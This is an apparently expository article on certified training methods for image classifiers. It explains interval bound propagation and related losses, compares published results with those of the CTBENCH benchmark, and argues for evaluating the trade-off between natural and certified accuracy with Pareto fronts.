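# Metrics beyond certified accuracy for evaluating certified training methods

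## How certified training works and how it is usually scored

Certified training methods train neural networks so that a program can then prove, for a given input, that no small change to that input alters the network's answer. Without such a guarantee, an attacker can often make an image classifier mislabel an image it had classified correctly by changing each pixel too slightly for a person to notice. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation. Researchers rank certified training methods mostly by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. Some studies also measure accuracy on unperturbed images, accuracy under attack, the time that training and proving take, and properties of the trained network.

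### The worst-case loss

A classifier takes an image x and returns one score per class, called a logit; the class with the highest logit is the prediction. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, usually cross-entropy, which is small when the correct class's logit is well above all the others. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote robust training as a min-max problem. The weights should minimise the average, over the data, of the worst-case loss

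L*(x, y) = the largest value of L(f(x′), y) over all x′ that differ from x by at most ε in any pixel,

where f is the network and y the correct label. The number ε is the perturbation radius, and measuring a change by its largest single entry is what the L∞ norm does. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, a radius of 2/255 lets every pixel become up to two brightness steps lighter or darker, all of them at once and each in its own direction.

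Computing L* exactly is NP-hard (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023, *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*), so nobody can do it for a network of useful size. Training methods therefore use estimates, which can be too high or too low.

An attack errs low. The usual one is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point in the allowed region, computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel one fixed step η in the direction that raises the loss, and clips the result back into the region:

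x′ ← clip(x′ + η · sign(gradient of L at x′)).

PGD returns the worst point it has found. That point is a real perturbation, so its loss cannot exceed L*, but it may fall short. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many random starts, saw that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. The conjecture does not cover other kinds of attack. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight that the network still classified correctly after 200 PGD steps with ten random restarts. Exhaustive search then found a perturbation within the same radius of 0.1 that the network classified as a two. Adversarial training uses the points PGD returns, so it can miss such perturbations too.

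Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces each value passing through the network with a range that is certain to contain it but may be wider than necessary. For a linear layer with weights W and offset b, a range with centre μ and half-width r becomes one with centre Wμ + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. For a ReLU, the activation function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, IBP applies the function to both ends of the range.

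*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark of certified training methods, gives the example of a network y = 2 − ReLU(x1 + x2), where x1 and x2 each lie in [−1, 1]. Their sum lies in [−2, 2], the ReLU maps that interval to [0, 2], and subtracting from 2 gives y in [0, 2]. These few steps of arithmetic prove that y is never negative for any of the infinitely many possible inputs.

Suppose an attacker wants a low y and runs PGD on the same network. At the starting point (0.3, 0.1), y is 1.6 and raising either input lowers it, so PGD moves to (1, 1) and finds the true minimum of 0. At (−0.5, −0.2), the sum is negative, so the ReLU outputs zero. Small moves don't change y there, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it is, returning y = 2 as the worst case. Half of all possible starting points have this problem, which is one reason careful evaluations restart the attack several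 times.

IBP happens to be exact here. It stops being exact once the same input reaches the output along several paths, because interval arithmetic takes the worst case for each path separately. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example y = −ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(−x1 − x2), with inputs in [−2, 2], where the goal is to prove that y > −5. Each ReLU has the range [0, 4], so IBP can prove only that y ≥ −8. But the two ReLUs can never both be positive, so the true minimum is −4, and IBP fails to prove a claim that is true.

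To turn bounds into a training loss, one computes cross-entropy on the worst logits the bounds allow. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, draw a small two-class network in which the wrong class's logit, at its worst, stays 0.3 below the correct one, while the interval bound allows it to rise 0.6 above. For two classes cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^d), where d is the wrong logit minus the right one. The true worst-case loss is then 0.55, and the loss computed from the bounds, called the verified loss, is 1.04. An attack that got only as far as d = −0.8, to invent a figure, would give an adversarial loss of 0.37. In general

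adversarial loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ verified loss.

Training on the left-hand side produces networks that resist attacks but are very hard to prove anything about. Training on the right-hand side instead penalizes the network for errors that appear only because the bounds are loose, which lowers its accuracy on ordinary images.

In practice, IBP's loose interval bounds have trained better networks than most tighter bounds have. Müller and colleagues attribute this to the harder optimisation problems that tighter bounds create. IBP also takes little compute, about two forward passes through the network. Gowal and colleagues found that a network trained on interval bounds adapts until those bounds are close to the true values for that network, even if they would be loose for another.

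### Six training methods

The basic method shares the name IBP with the arithmetic. Gowal and colleagues trained on

κ · (loss on the clean image) + (1 − κ) · (verified loss),

starting with κ = 1 and lowering it to 1/2, while ε grew from 0 to its target. Without the gradual start the bounds are so loose that training becomes unstable. Later studies run a version with a special weight initialisation, an added regulariser and batch normalisation, a standard rescaling of each layer's values.

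*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced CROWN-IBP, which keeps interval bounds for the inner layers and computes a tighter bound for the output. The tighter bound uses a technique called CROWN, which encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and works backwards from the output to the input. A weight β mixes this bound with the plain interval bound, and in the original recipe β falls from 1 to 0 during training. The mixture is still a valid bound, so the training loss is never lower than the worst-case loss.

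The four newer methods give up that guarantee during training in exchange for a more accurate estimate. The later proofs are still sound, because a separate program makes them on the finished network. SABR, by Müller and colleagues, runs PGD to find a point with high loss, puts a small box of radius λε around it, shifts the box if needed to keep it inside the allowed region, and propagates intervals for that box alone. When λ = 1, the box is the whole region and SABR is the same as IBP. As λ approaches 0, SABR approaches adversarial training.

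TAPS, introduced in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023), divides the network instead of shrinking the region. It propagates intervals through the early layers to get a box of possible intermediate values, then runs PGD inside that box through the remaining layers, with a separate attack for each wrong class. Interval propagation overestimates the worst-case loss and PGD underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel. TAPS multiplies the resulting loss by the ordinary IBP loss, so an image's combined loss is small once either of the two is small. STAPS, from the same paper, starts from SABR's small box instead of the full region.

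MTL-IBP has the simplest formula of the four. De Palma and colleagues take a weighted average of the two losses:

L = (1 − α) · (adversarial loss) + α · (verified loss).

In the two-class example, α = 0.1 gives a loss of 0.44, below the true worst case of 0.55, and α = 0.5 gives 0.70, above it. De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses expressive if adjusting a single parameter raises it continuously from the adversarial loss to the verified loss, and prove that MTL-IBP and SABR qualify. They also found that, contrary to common belief, the best setting on held-out CIFAR-10 images was often not the one whose loss came closest to the true worst case.

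Every one of these methods has at least one trade-off parameter, a setting that exchanges accuracy on clean images for provability.

| Method | Main trade-off parameters | Direction that favours clean images |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | κ, the weight on the clean loss | higher κ |
| CROWN-IBP | κ; also β, the weight on the tighter bound | higher κ; no fixed direction for β |
| SABR | λ, the relative size of the small box | smaller λ |
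| TAPS | number of layers left to PGD; weight on the TAPS gradient | usually more layers; higher weight |
| STAPS | those of SABR and TAPS together | as for SABR and TAPS |
| MTL-IBP | α, the weight on the verified loss | smaller α |

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) uses τ for SABR's λ, while CTBENCH uses it for MTL-IBP's α. More general settings also shift the balance, such as training at a larger radius than the test radius.

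As α falls from 1, clean accuracy rises steadily, while certified accuracy under a strong verifier may also rise at first before dropping sharply. The best α for certified accuracy depends on the verifier. De Palma and colleagues expect less precise verifiers to need a larger α, because a network trained with little weight on the bounds may be robust even when a weak verifier cannot prove it.

### Three accuracies and their order

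Natural accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a given attack has searched for a perturbation within ε that causes an error. Certified accuracy is the share it classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no perturbation within ε changes the prediction. Many papers report certified error, also called verified error, which is one minus certified accuracy.

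Between the last two lies a quantity that nobody can usually observe, true robust accuracy: the share of images for which no harmful perturbation exists, proof or no proof. On the same images and at the same radius,

certified ≤ true robust ≤ adversarial ≤ natural.

Each step holds because one set of images contains another. A sound verifier never proves a false claim, so every certified image is robust. A robust image has no harmful perturbation for an attack to find, so it survives the attack. An image that the network misclassifies without any perturbation has already failed, so every image that survives the attack is classified correctly when unperturbed.

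In a hypothetical test set of 100 images, a network classifies 80 correctly, so its natural accuracy is 80%. An attack changes the prediction on 12 of those 80, so adversarial accuracy is 68%. The attack missed harmful perturbations for 3 of the remaining 68 images, so true robust accuracy is 65%. The verifier proves robustness for 61 of those 65 and runs out of time on the other 4, so certified accuracy is 61%.

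A reader of the published figures sees only 80, 68 and 61. The 7 images that were neither attacked successfully nor verified are undecided, and the reader cannot tell that 3 of them are vulnerable and 4 are safe. A stronger attack could lower adversarial accuracy from 68 to 65, and a better verifier could raise certified accuracy from 61 to 65, without any change to the network. Adversarial accuracy therefore depends on both the network and the attack, and certified accuracy depends on both the network and the verifier.

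### Verifiers, branch and bound, and timeouts

The margin is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit. A verifier computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole allowed region, and a positive bound proves robustness. Incomplete verifiers such as IBP and CROWN compute one bound quickly, but a negative result is inconclusive. Complete verifiers can decide every case given enough time, and the leading ones use branch and bound.

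In the example from Bunel and colleagues, the claim is that y > −5 for y = −ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(−x1 − x2), but IBP proves only that y ≥ −8. Splitting the problem on the sign of x1 + x2 gives a tighter bound. When the sum is positive or zero, the second ReLU outputs zero, so y = −(x1 + x2), which is at least −4. When the sum is negative, the first ReLU outputs zero, so y = x1 + x2, which is also at least −4. Both bounds are above −5, so the claim is proved.

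One split is rarely enough in a real network. The algorithm keeps a list of subproblems, computes a lower bound for each, and discards those whose bound proves the claim. It then splits each of the others on another ReLU. *Fast and Complete* (2020) describes a common way to compute the bounds, which is to relax every ReLU to a set of linear constraints and pass the problem to a linear-programming solver. Meanwhile, an attack searches the subproblems for a real counterexample. If it finds one, the claim is false and the run ends. Only neurons whose input can take either sign within the region need splitting, but every split can double the number of cases, so 30 such neurons can produce more than a billion.

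So evaluators set a timeout. Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes per image, fell back on a faster relaxation if the solver timed out, and counted the image as attackable if that failed too. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues try IBP first, then CROWN-IBP, and run the complete verifier MN-BaB only on images neither certifies, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Kaulen and colleagues use the same limit with another complete verifier, αβ-CROWN. If all 10,000 images in a test set reached that limit, verifying them one after another would take about 116 days. With a timeout, a complete verifier is in effect incomplete, so the certified accuracy it yields is a lower bound on true robustness.

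The choice of verifier can greatly change a network's verified error. Zhang and colleagues used IBP to train a small network on handwritten digits at radius 0.3. Its verified error was 10.68% with interval bounds and 65.26% with CROWN, although CROWN's bounds are typically much tighter, because the network had adapted to interval bounds. Adversarially trained networks withstand strong attacks but can be hard to verify. In CTBENCH, the verifier certified none of the first ten images it tried on them.

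### The standard test settings

Most comparisons use three image datasets and five combinations of dataset and radius.

| Dataset | Images | Radius ε | In brightness steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, 10 classes | 0.1 and 0.3 | 25.5 and 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 colour photographs, 10 classes | 2/255 and 8/255 | 2 and 8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64 × 64 colour photographs, 200 classes | 1/255 | 1 |

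The radii differ because some tasks tolerate larger changes to the image than others. A digit contrasts strongly with its background, so it stays recognizable after a change of 25 steps per pixel, while a small photograph of a cat tolerates much less. The usual network is CNN7, which has seven convolutional and fully connected layers and more than ten million parameters.

The radius also changes which training recipe works. When Mao and colleagues tuned MTL-IBP for CTBENCH, they searched weights on the verified loss between 0.01 and 0.05 for MNIST at 0.1, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and Tiny ImageNet, and between 0.4 and 0.6 for MNIST at 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255. At the small radii, then, the method is close to adversarial training with a small IBP term, and certification relies heavily on a complete verifier after training.

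A typical results table gives each method one row per setting, with one natural and one certified accuracy, both from a single configuration. Researchers tune that configuration for different goals. In CTBENCH the goal is the highest certified accuracy, and gains in natural accuracy are "seen as a bonus". De Palma and colleagues tuned for the sum of the two, according to Kaulen and colleagues, and most other publications do not disclose their objective. Many researchers also tune on the same test images they use for their reported results, which De Palma and colleagues describe as "seemingly standard practice in the area" and Kaulen and colleagues as clearly problematic. The ranking of two methods in such a table can therefore depend on which values of λ or α the researchers chose.

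## What happened when CTBench retuned every method

Retraining and verifying earlier certified training methods takes a lot of compute, so most researchers who introduce a new method copy the earlier accuracies from the original papers, even though those papers used different training schedules, verifiers and timeouts. Mao and colleagues built CTBENCH to compare the methods in one codebase, with one verifier and systematic tuning for each method. Most methods improved, especially the older ones, and much of the newer methods' advantage disappeared at larger radii. CTBENCH kept certified accuracy as the main metric, as the previous benchmark had.

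### The earlier benchmark

In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Li, Xie and Li (2020) surveyed the field and built what they describe as the first large-scale benchmark of certified robustness. Their toolbox covers more than 20 verification and training methods, and they scored all of them by certified accuracy.

For deterministic methods, whose proofs involve no chance, the comparison covered verifiers rather than training methods. It used seven network designs for CIFAR-10, each trained once with PGD adversarial training and once with CROWN-IBP. Every verifier had 60 seconds per image on the same 100 test images at radius 8/255, and a timeout counted as a failure. With only 100 images, a certified accuracy near 40% has a standard error of about five points.

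On the largest network, with about 200,000 neurons, adversarial training gave 66% natural accuracy and 41% accuracy under a PGD attack, but no verifier certified any images. CROWN-IBP training gave 46% natural accuracy and 31% under PGD, and the IBP verifier certified 28% of images. CROWN-IBP's 28-point lead in certified accuracy came with a 20-point loss in natural accuracy.

Li and colleagues also keep a leaderboard of the highest certified accuracies in peer-reviewed papers up to August 2022. It has no column for natural accuracy, so readers can't see how much accuracy an entry lost on clean images.

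By 2025 Mao and colleagues considered this benchmark outdated. They give its best certified accuracies as 89% on MNIST at radius 0.3 and 51% on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. Newer methods it omits, such as SABR and MTL-IBP, had passed 93% and 62%. The benchmark's figures were low even for 2022, when the leaderboard already listed published results of 93.20% on MNIST and, for deterministic methods, 60.5% on CIFAR-10.

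The leaderboard's top entry for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was higher still, at 68.2%. It came from randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and gives a guarantee that holds with a set probability, typically 99.9%. CTBENCH leaves such methods out of its main comparison. In a side test of a smoothing method from 2024, smoothing reached at most 51.98% at this radius, and Mao and colleagues concluded that deterministic methods lead under the L∞ norm. That conclusion is doubtful for small radii, because the 68.2% entry is above every CTBENCH result at 2/255.

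### Putting the methods on an equal footing

CTBENCH covers IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP. All six train the CNN7 network with the same optimiser and the same number of passes through the data, from 70 on MNIST to 240 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The loss always has the form

(1 − w) · (clean loss) + w · (robust loss) + (regularisation),

where the robust loss is the one that defines the method.

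While moving the methods into one library, Mao and colleagues found two problems with batch normalisation in earlier code. Batch normalisation uses the mean and variance of the current batch of images. When a batch is too large for memory, programs process it in pieces and add up the gradients. Earlier code computed the mean and variance from each piece instead of the whole batch, which made these statistics less reliable. It also used one set of statistics for the attack and the robust loss and another for the clean loss. The two losses were therefore computed, in effect, on slightly different networks, and training on a mixture of them did not work properly. CTBench computes the statistics once per training step, from the full batch.

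CTBench tuned each method in each setting with a grid search over the strength of L1 regularisation (a penalty on the absolute size of the weights), values of w between 0.7 and 1, and some parameters specific to each method. Kaulen and colleagues report that this took up to 250 evaluations. The search was wider for some methods than for others. For instance, it covered three values per setting for MTL-IBP's weight on the verified loss, while SABR's box size mostly stayed at its published value.

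Even a general setting like L1 regularisation can matter more than the choice of method. For IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, changing only the L1 strength varied certified accuracy between 54.11% and 55.99%, a range of 1.88 points. The three best methods on the same benchmark are within 0.80 points of each other.

Mao and colleagues say that they cannot in general separate the improvement due to better code from the improvement due to tuning, because values of w below 1 are usable only with the batch normalisation fix. They do give one example of the split, for IBP on MNIST at 0.3. The published certified accuracy was 93.10%, the same hyperparameters in the new code gave 93.18%, and tuning raised this to 93.80%.

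In another test, the choice of code made a much larger difference. The group trained a smaller five-layer network on MNIST with CTBENCH and with the code of De Palma and colleagues, using the same hyperparameters for both.

| Method | Certified accuracy, code of De Palma and colleagues (%) | Certified accuracy, CTBENCH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 81.81 | 92.88 |
| SABR | 90.87 | 92.62 |
| MTL-IBP | 91.45 | 92.49 |

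MTL-IBP is best with the older code, and IBP is almost ten points behind. The order reverses with CTBENCH, but the differences are so small that a different random seed could change the ranking. The test somewhat favours CTBENCH because the hyperparameters came from CTBENCH's tuning on CNN7.

### Published results and CTBENCH results

Each cell in the next two tables gives the published figure, then the CTBENCH figure. The published figures are the best of three runs with different random seeds, while CTBENCH uses one fixed seed throughout, so the comparison slightly disadvantages CTBENCH.

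Certified accuracy (%):

| Method | MNIST 0.1 | MNIST 0.3 | CIFAR-10 2/255 | CIFAR-10 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 97.95 → 98.26 | 93.10 → 93.80 | 52.85 → 55.99 | 34.97 → 35.28 | 17.87 → 19.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 97.76 → 98.21 | 92.98 → 93.90 | 53.97 → 57.11 | 33.38 → 32.59 | 17.93 → 22.14 |
| SABR | 98.22 → 98.40 | 93.40 → 93.68 | 62.84 → 63.61 | 35.13 → 35.34 | 20.46 → 20.96 |
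| TAPS | 98.39 → 98.52 | 93.62 → 93.95 | 61.56 → 61.27 | 35.10 → 35.25 | 20.82 → 21.58 |
| STAPS | 98.37 → 98.47 | 93.51 → 93.64 | 62.98 → 64.21 | 34.65 → 35.11 | 22.16 → 22.31 |
| MTL-IBP | 98.38 → 98.37 | 93.62 → 93.90 | 63.24 → 64.41 | 35.44 → 35.41 | 26.09 → 27.73 |

Natural accuracy (%):

| Method | MNIST 0.1 | MNIST 0.3 | CIFAR-10 2/255 | CIFAR-10 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
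| IBP | 98.84 → 98.87 | 97.67 → 98.54 | 66.84 → 67.49 | 48.94 → 48.51 | 25.92 → 26.77 |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.83 → 98.94 | 98.18 → 98.48 | 71.52 → 67.60 | 46.29 → 48.25 | 25.62 → 28.44 |
| SABR | 99.23 → 99.08 | 98.75 → 98.66 | 79.24 → 77.86 | 52.38 → 52.71 | 28.85 → 30.58 |
| TAPS | 99.19 → 99.16 | 97.94 → 98.56 | 75.09 → 74.44 | 49.76 → 49.96 | 28.34 → 28.64 |
| STAPS | 99.15 → 99.11 | 98.53 → 98.74 | 79.76 → 77.05 | 52.82 → 51.49 | 28.98 → 30.63 |
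| MTL-IBP | 99.25 → 99.18 | 98.80 → 98.74 | 80.11 → 78.82 | 53.35 → 54.28 | 37.56 → 35.97 |

Certified accuracy rose in 26 of the 30 cases. Many of the gains are small, so Mao and colleagues repeated the training with three seeds and reported averages and standard deviations. In 15 of the 30 cases, the average is more than three standard deviations above the published figure. Twelve of those cases are for IBP, CROWN-IBP and SABR, and none of them is at CIFAR-10 8/255.

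Since the older methods gained most, the newer ones lost part of their lead. On MNIST at 0.3, Mao and colleagues compare the certified error of IBP with that of the best method:

- published results: (100 − 93.10) / (100 − 93.62) − 1 = 6.90 / 6.38 − 1 = 8.15%
- CTBENCH: (100 − 93.80) / (100 − 93.95) − 1 = 6.20 / 6.05 − 1 = 2.48%

IBP's error was 8.15% larger than the best method's in the published results and 2.48% larger after retuning. The best method's lead shrank from 52 to 15 of the 10,000 test images. Averaged over three seeds, IBP reaches 93.82% and TAPS 93.90%, each with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so even the lead of 15 images may be due to chance. IBP itself has improved by far more than 15 images over the years, from 91.95% for the original version to 93.10% for a 2021 version with better initialisation and batch normalisation, according to the leaderboard of Li and colleagues.

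The best method's lead over IBP also shrank in the other four settings. It fell from 0.47 points to 0.13 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, from 0.44 to 0.26 on MNIST at 0.1, from 10.39 to 8.42 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and from 8.22 to 7.91 on Tiny ImageNet. The newer methods therefore still have a large advantage on colour images at small radii.

Part of the older methods' gain at 2/255 comes from the verifier, not training. A comparison by Kaulen and colleagues indicates that the published figures for IBP and CROWN-IBP come from incomplete verification. If CTBench had used only its incomplete verifiers, its CROWN-IBP network would have scored 54.86%, 0.89 points above the published figure. The complete verifier, MN-BaB, adds the remaining 2.25 points of the gain.

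The choice of verifier can reverse the whole ranking. At 2/255, the six networks rank, from best to worst, MTL-IBP, STAPS, SABR, TAPS, CROWN-IBP, IBP when verified with MN-BaB. With the IBP verifier the order is reversed, from 54.22% for the IBP network down to 0.62% for MTL-IBP. The choice between complete verifiers seems to matter much less. Mao and colleagues compared MN-BaB with OVAL, the verifier that De Palma and colleagues used, and at 2/255 the results differed on only 15 of 10,000 images.

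CTBENCH's claim to a new state of the art applies to IBP-based methods. In a table by De Palma and colleagues, SortNet, a network with a special architecture, has 40.39% certified and 54.84% natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Both figures are higher than any CTBENCH result in that setting.

### Gains in certified accuracy that cost natural accuracy

Mao and colleagues write that natural accuracy also increased in most cases. In their table it rose in 16 cases and fell in 14. Natural and certified accuracy both rose in 14 cases, and in 12 others certified accuracy rose while natural accuracy fell. Most of the large trade-offs between the two are at CIFAR-10 2/255. The table below shows the changes there in percentage points, with their sum in the last column.

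| Method | Certified accuracy | Natural accuracy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | +3.14 | +0.65 | +3.79 |
| CROWN-IBP | +3.14 | −3.92 | −0.78 |
| SABR | +0.77 | −1.38 | −0.61 |
| TAPS | −0.29 | −0.65 | −0.94 |
| STAPS | +1.23 | −2.71 | −1.48 |
| MTL-IBP | +1.17 | −1.29 | −0.12 |

By certified accuracy, retuning improved five of the six methods. By the sum of the two accuracies, it improved only IBP.

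MTL-IBP is the clearest case of a move along the trade-off between natural and certified accuracy. Both groups trained CNN7 and used complete verifiers that agree on nearly every image, and the sum of the two accuracies hardly changed. The tuning grids may explain the move. De Palma and colleagues found the best balance with a weight on the verified loss between 0.001 and 0.01. CTBENCH selected 0.01, the smallest weight it tried, which favours certified accuracy. At 8/255, CTBENCH chose 0.5, about where De Palma and colleagues had found the best balance, and MTL-IBP's certified accuracy stayed almost the same while its natural accuracy rose by 0.93 points.

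CROWN-IBP shows the largest exchange, with certified accuracy rising from 53.97% to 57.11% and natural accuracy falling by 3.92 points. Not all of this is due to tuning. As Kaulen and colleagues point out, the published result came from a different architecture and a longer training schedule. When they retrained CROWN-IBP on CNN7 with an existing recipe, natural accuracy was 67.26%, close to CTBENCH's 67.60%, so most of the loss probably comes from the change of network and recipe. A reader who saw only the certified accuracy would miss both the loss and its likely cause.

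### Equal certified accuracy at 8/255

Certified accuracy can also make two quite different networks look the same. These are CTBENCH's averages and standard deviations over three seeds for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Method | Certified accuracy (%) | Natural accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 34.99 ± 0.28 | 48.74 ± 0.23 |
| CROWN-IBP | 32.49 ± 0.18 | 48.24 ± 0.09 |
| SABR | 34.97 ± 0.62 | 52.51 ± 0.38 |
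| TAPS | 34.89 ± 0.40 | 49.82 ± 0.28 |
| STAPS | 35.32 ± 0.25 | 51.46 ± 0.25 |
| MTL-IBP | 35.23 ± 0.18 | 53.72 ± 0.49 |

All the methods except CROWN-IBP are within 0.43 points of each other in certified accuracy, which is about how much results vary between seeds. The best method is also unclear, since MTL-IBP comes first in the single-seed table, while STAPS has the highest average here.

IBP and MTL-IBP differ by only 0.24 points in certified accuracy, less than IBP's standard deviation. MTL-IBP's natural accuracy is 4.98 points higher, ten times the larger of the two standard deviations, so it classifies about 500 more of the 10,000 clean test images correctly. MTL-IBP is therefore the better of these two networks on accuracy alone.

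This qualifies one of CTBENCH's main conclusions, that the advantage of recent methods over IBP drops sharply at large radii. The advantage in certified accuracy does drop, but MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in natural accuracy is at least as large in CTBENCH as the 4.41 points in the published results for this setting.

CROWN-IBP's poor result may be due to loss fusion, a shortcut in CTBENCH that bounds the final loss directly instead of computing a separate bound for each class. Loss fusion saves time on datasets with many classes, and CROWN-IBP is too slow for Tiny ImageNet without it. Kaulen and colleagues turned it off for CIFAR-10 because they generally got better results that way. Even when a benchmark runs every method in one codebase, its designers have to choose one version of each, and that choice can worsen a method's results.

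### What each group tuned for

These comparisons depend on what each group was trying to maximise. CTBENCH's search reflects its focus on certified accuracy. For IBP and CROWN-IBP, the search selected w = 1 in all five settings, which removes the clean loss from training.

According to Kaulen and colleagues, De Palma and colleagues tuned for the sum of the two accuracies. But in their study on held-out CIFAR-10 images, De Palma and colleagues selected the network with the smallest sum of the ordinary loss on clean images and a branch-and-bound estimate of the worst-case loss. The two sums are similar but can select different networks, because loss, unlike accuracy, also depends on how confident the network is.

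According to Kaulen and colleagues, many papers do not state their tuning objective, including those behind CROWN-IBP, SABR, TAPS and the 2021 version of IBP. They say researchers mostly adjusted settings by hand until one configuration compared well with the best earlier results. If so, the target could differ from paper to paper.

One way to compare these objectives is by how much natural accuracy a method can lose per point of certified accuracy gained and still score better. For the sum, the limit is one point. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, switching from the published configuration to CTBENCH's lowered natural accuracy by 1.10 points per certified point gained for MTL-IBP and by 2.20 for STAPS. Both switches therefore lower the sum, but they count as improvements under an objective that includes only certified accuracy. Under that objective, losing ten points of natural accuracy to certify one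 more image would also be an improvement.

Mao and colleagues defend their choice to favour certified accuracy by pointing out that earlier work had the same goal, and they add curves for SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP that show how natural and certified accuracy change together at 2/255. There are other reasons for the choice. Provable robustness is the purpose of certified training, and anyone who cares only about clean images can train CNN7 in the ordinary way and get 91.27% on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy also partly accounts for natural accuracy, since an image counts only if the network classifies it correctly. Finally, a single objective gives every method the same target, which was not the case for the published figures.

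The curves also partly support tuning for certified accuracy. Weakening regularisation raises both natural and certified accuracy up to an optimal point, so this tuning avoids the region where a network is worse on both. But it stops at the peak of certified accuracy, where the curve is nearly flat. Slightly weaker regularisation might then gain noticeable natural accuracy for a small loss of certified accuracy, yet it would still score worse on CTBENCH's objective.

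Kaulen and colleagues object that CTBENCH tuned every method to one particular trade-off, which often favoured certified accuracy and markedly reduced natural accuracy on some benchmarks. In their view, the field has not agreed on which accuracy should come first, so a ranking based on one configuration per method depends on a choice that other researchers may not share. Giving every method the same objective makes the comparison fair for that objective, but does not show which method would win under another. They propose comparing Pareto fronts instead. A method's Pareto front is the set of its configurations for which no other configuration is at least as good on both accuracies and better on at least one.

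## How a trade-off curve between natural and certified accuracy is measured

Researchers have to train many networks with the same method to draw a curve of natural against certified accuracy. Some start from one well-tuned configuration and change only its trade-off parameter, which takes less compute but makes the curve depend on the settings that stay fixed. Kaulen and colleagues instead search over all the hyperparameters at once and keep the best combinations. Their search takes hundreds of training runs and relies on a fast estimate of certified accuracy that sometimes ranks networks wrongly.

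### Sweeping one parameter

Müller and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with SABR and varied only λ, the relative size of the small box, between 1 and 0.0125. They tested each network on the first 1,000 test images with three verifiers: IBP, DeepPoly (whose linear bounds resemble CROWN's) and the complete verifier MN-BaB. Natural accuracy rose as λ fell. At λ = 1, where SABR is the same as IBP training, the three verifiers certified nearly the same share of images. As λ decreased, certified accuracy dropped quickly under IBP and more slowly under DeepPoly, while under MN-BaB it first rose and then fell.

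Certified accuracy can rise as the box shrinks because only correctly classified images count toward it. A smaller box restricts the network less, so the network classifies more images correctly, and certified accuracy rises with natural accuracy as long as the verifier can still complete its proofs.

Three CTBENCH networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 give an idea of the scale of the trade-off. The SABR network, with λ = 0.1, is about 10 points better than the IBP network in natural accuracy and almost 8 points better in certified accuracy. The adversarially trained network, which corresponds to λ near 0, has 88.67% natural accuracy, another 11 points higher, but almost no certified accuracy. The three networks also differ in settings other than λ, so they are not a true sweep, but the curves that Mao and colleagues drew have the same shape.

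De Palma and colleagues swept α for MTL-IBP and two related losses, again on 1,000 images. CC-IBP averages the logit differences from the attack and from the interval bounds before computing the loss, and Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the two losses. At 2/255, the best trade-offs for CC-IBP were around α = 0.01. For Exp-IBP they were in a narrow range around 0.1, so a sweep with widely spaced values could miss them and make Exp-IBP look worse than it is.

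With 1,000 images, a certified accuracy of 64% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Comparisons between networks on one curve are more precise because every network is tested on the same images.

Such curves can also be the main evidence for a new method. In *Adaptive Certified Training*, Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2024) compute a separate robustness radius for each training image, train at those radii, and report better trade-off curves.

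A sweep is limited by the settings it holds fixed. At radius 2/255, De Palma and colleagues ran their sweep with a single-step attack, although the network in their main results table used eight steps, so the curve may not pass through their best result. At the same radius, Kaulen and colleagues found two SABR configurations with λ = 0.012. One reaches 83.10% natural and 60.03% certified accuracy, and the other reaches 81.96% and 64.11%. They differ in learning rate, L1 strength and training radius, among other settings, so a sweep of λ starting from one would not find the other.

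### Pareto dominance and hypervolume

One configuration Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracies and better on at least one. In the CTBENCH example, the SABR network dominates the IBP network, but neither the SABR network nor the adversarially trained network dominates the other. The Pareto front excludes dominated configurations. These include the ones on the rising part of a sweep, since the configuration at the peak has higher natural and certified accuracy than they do.

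Kaulen and colleagues list two configurations each for SABR and MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, which they picked from longer fronts for comparison with earlier papers:

| Configuration | Natural accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABR A | 81.96 | 64.11 | none |
| SABR B | 80.15 | 64.44 | none |
| MTL-IBP C | 79.95 | 63.99 | A and B |
| MTL-IBP D | 79.87 | 64.54 | none |

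Neither C nor D dominates the other, so both belong on a front for MTL-IBP alone. C is not on the joint front for the two methods, but D is, because it has the highest certified accuracy of the four.

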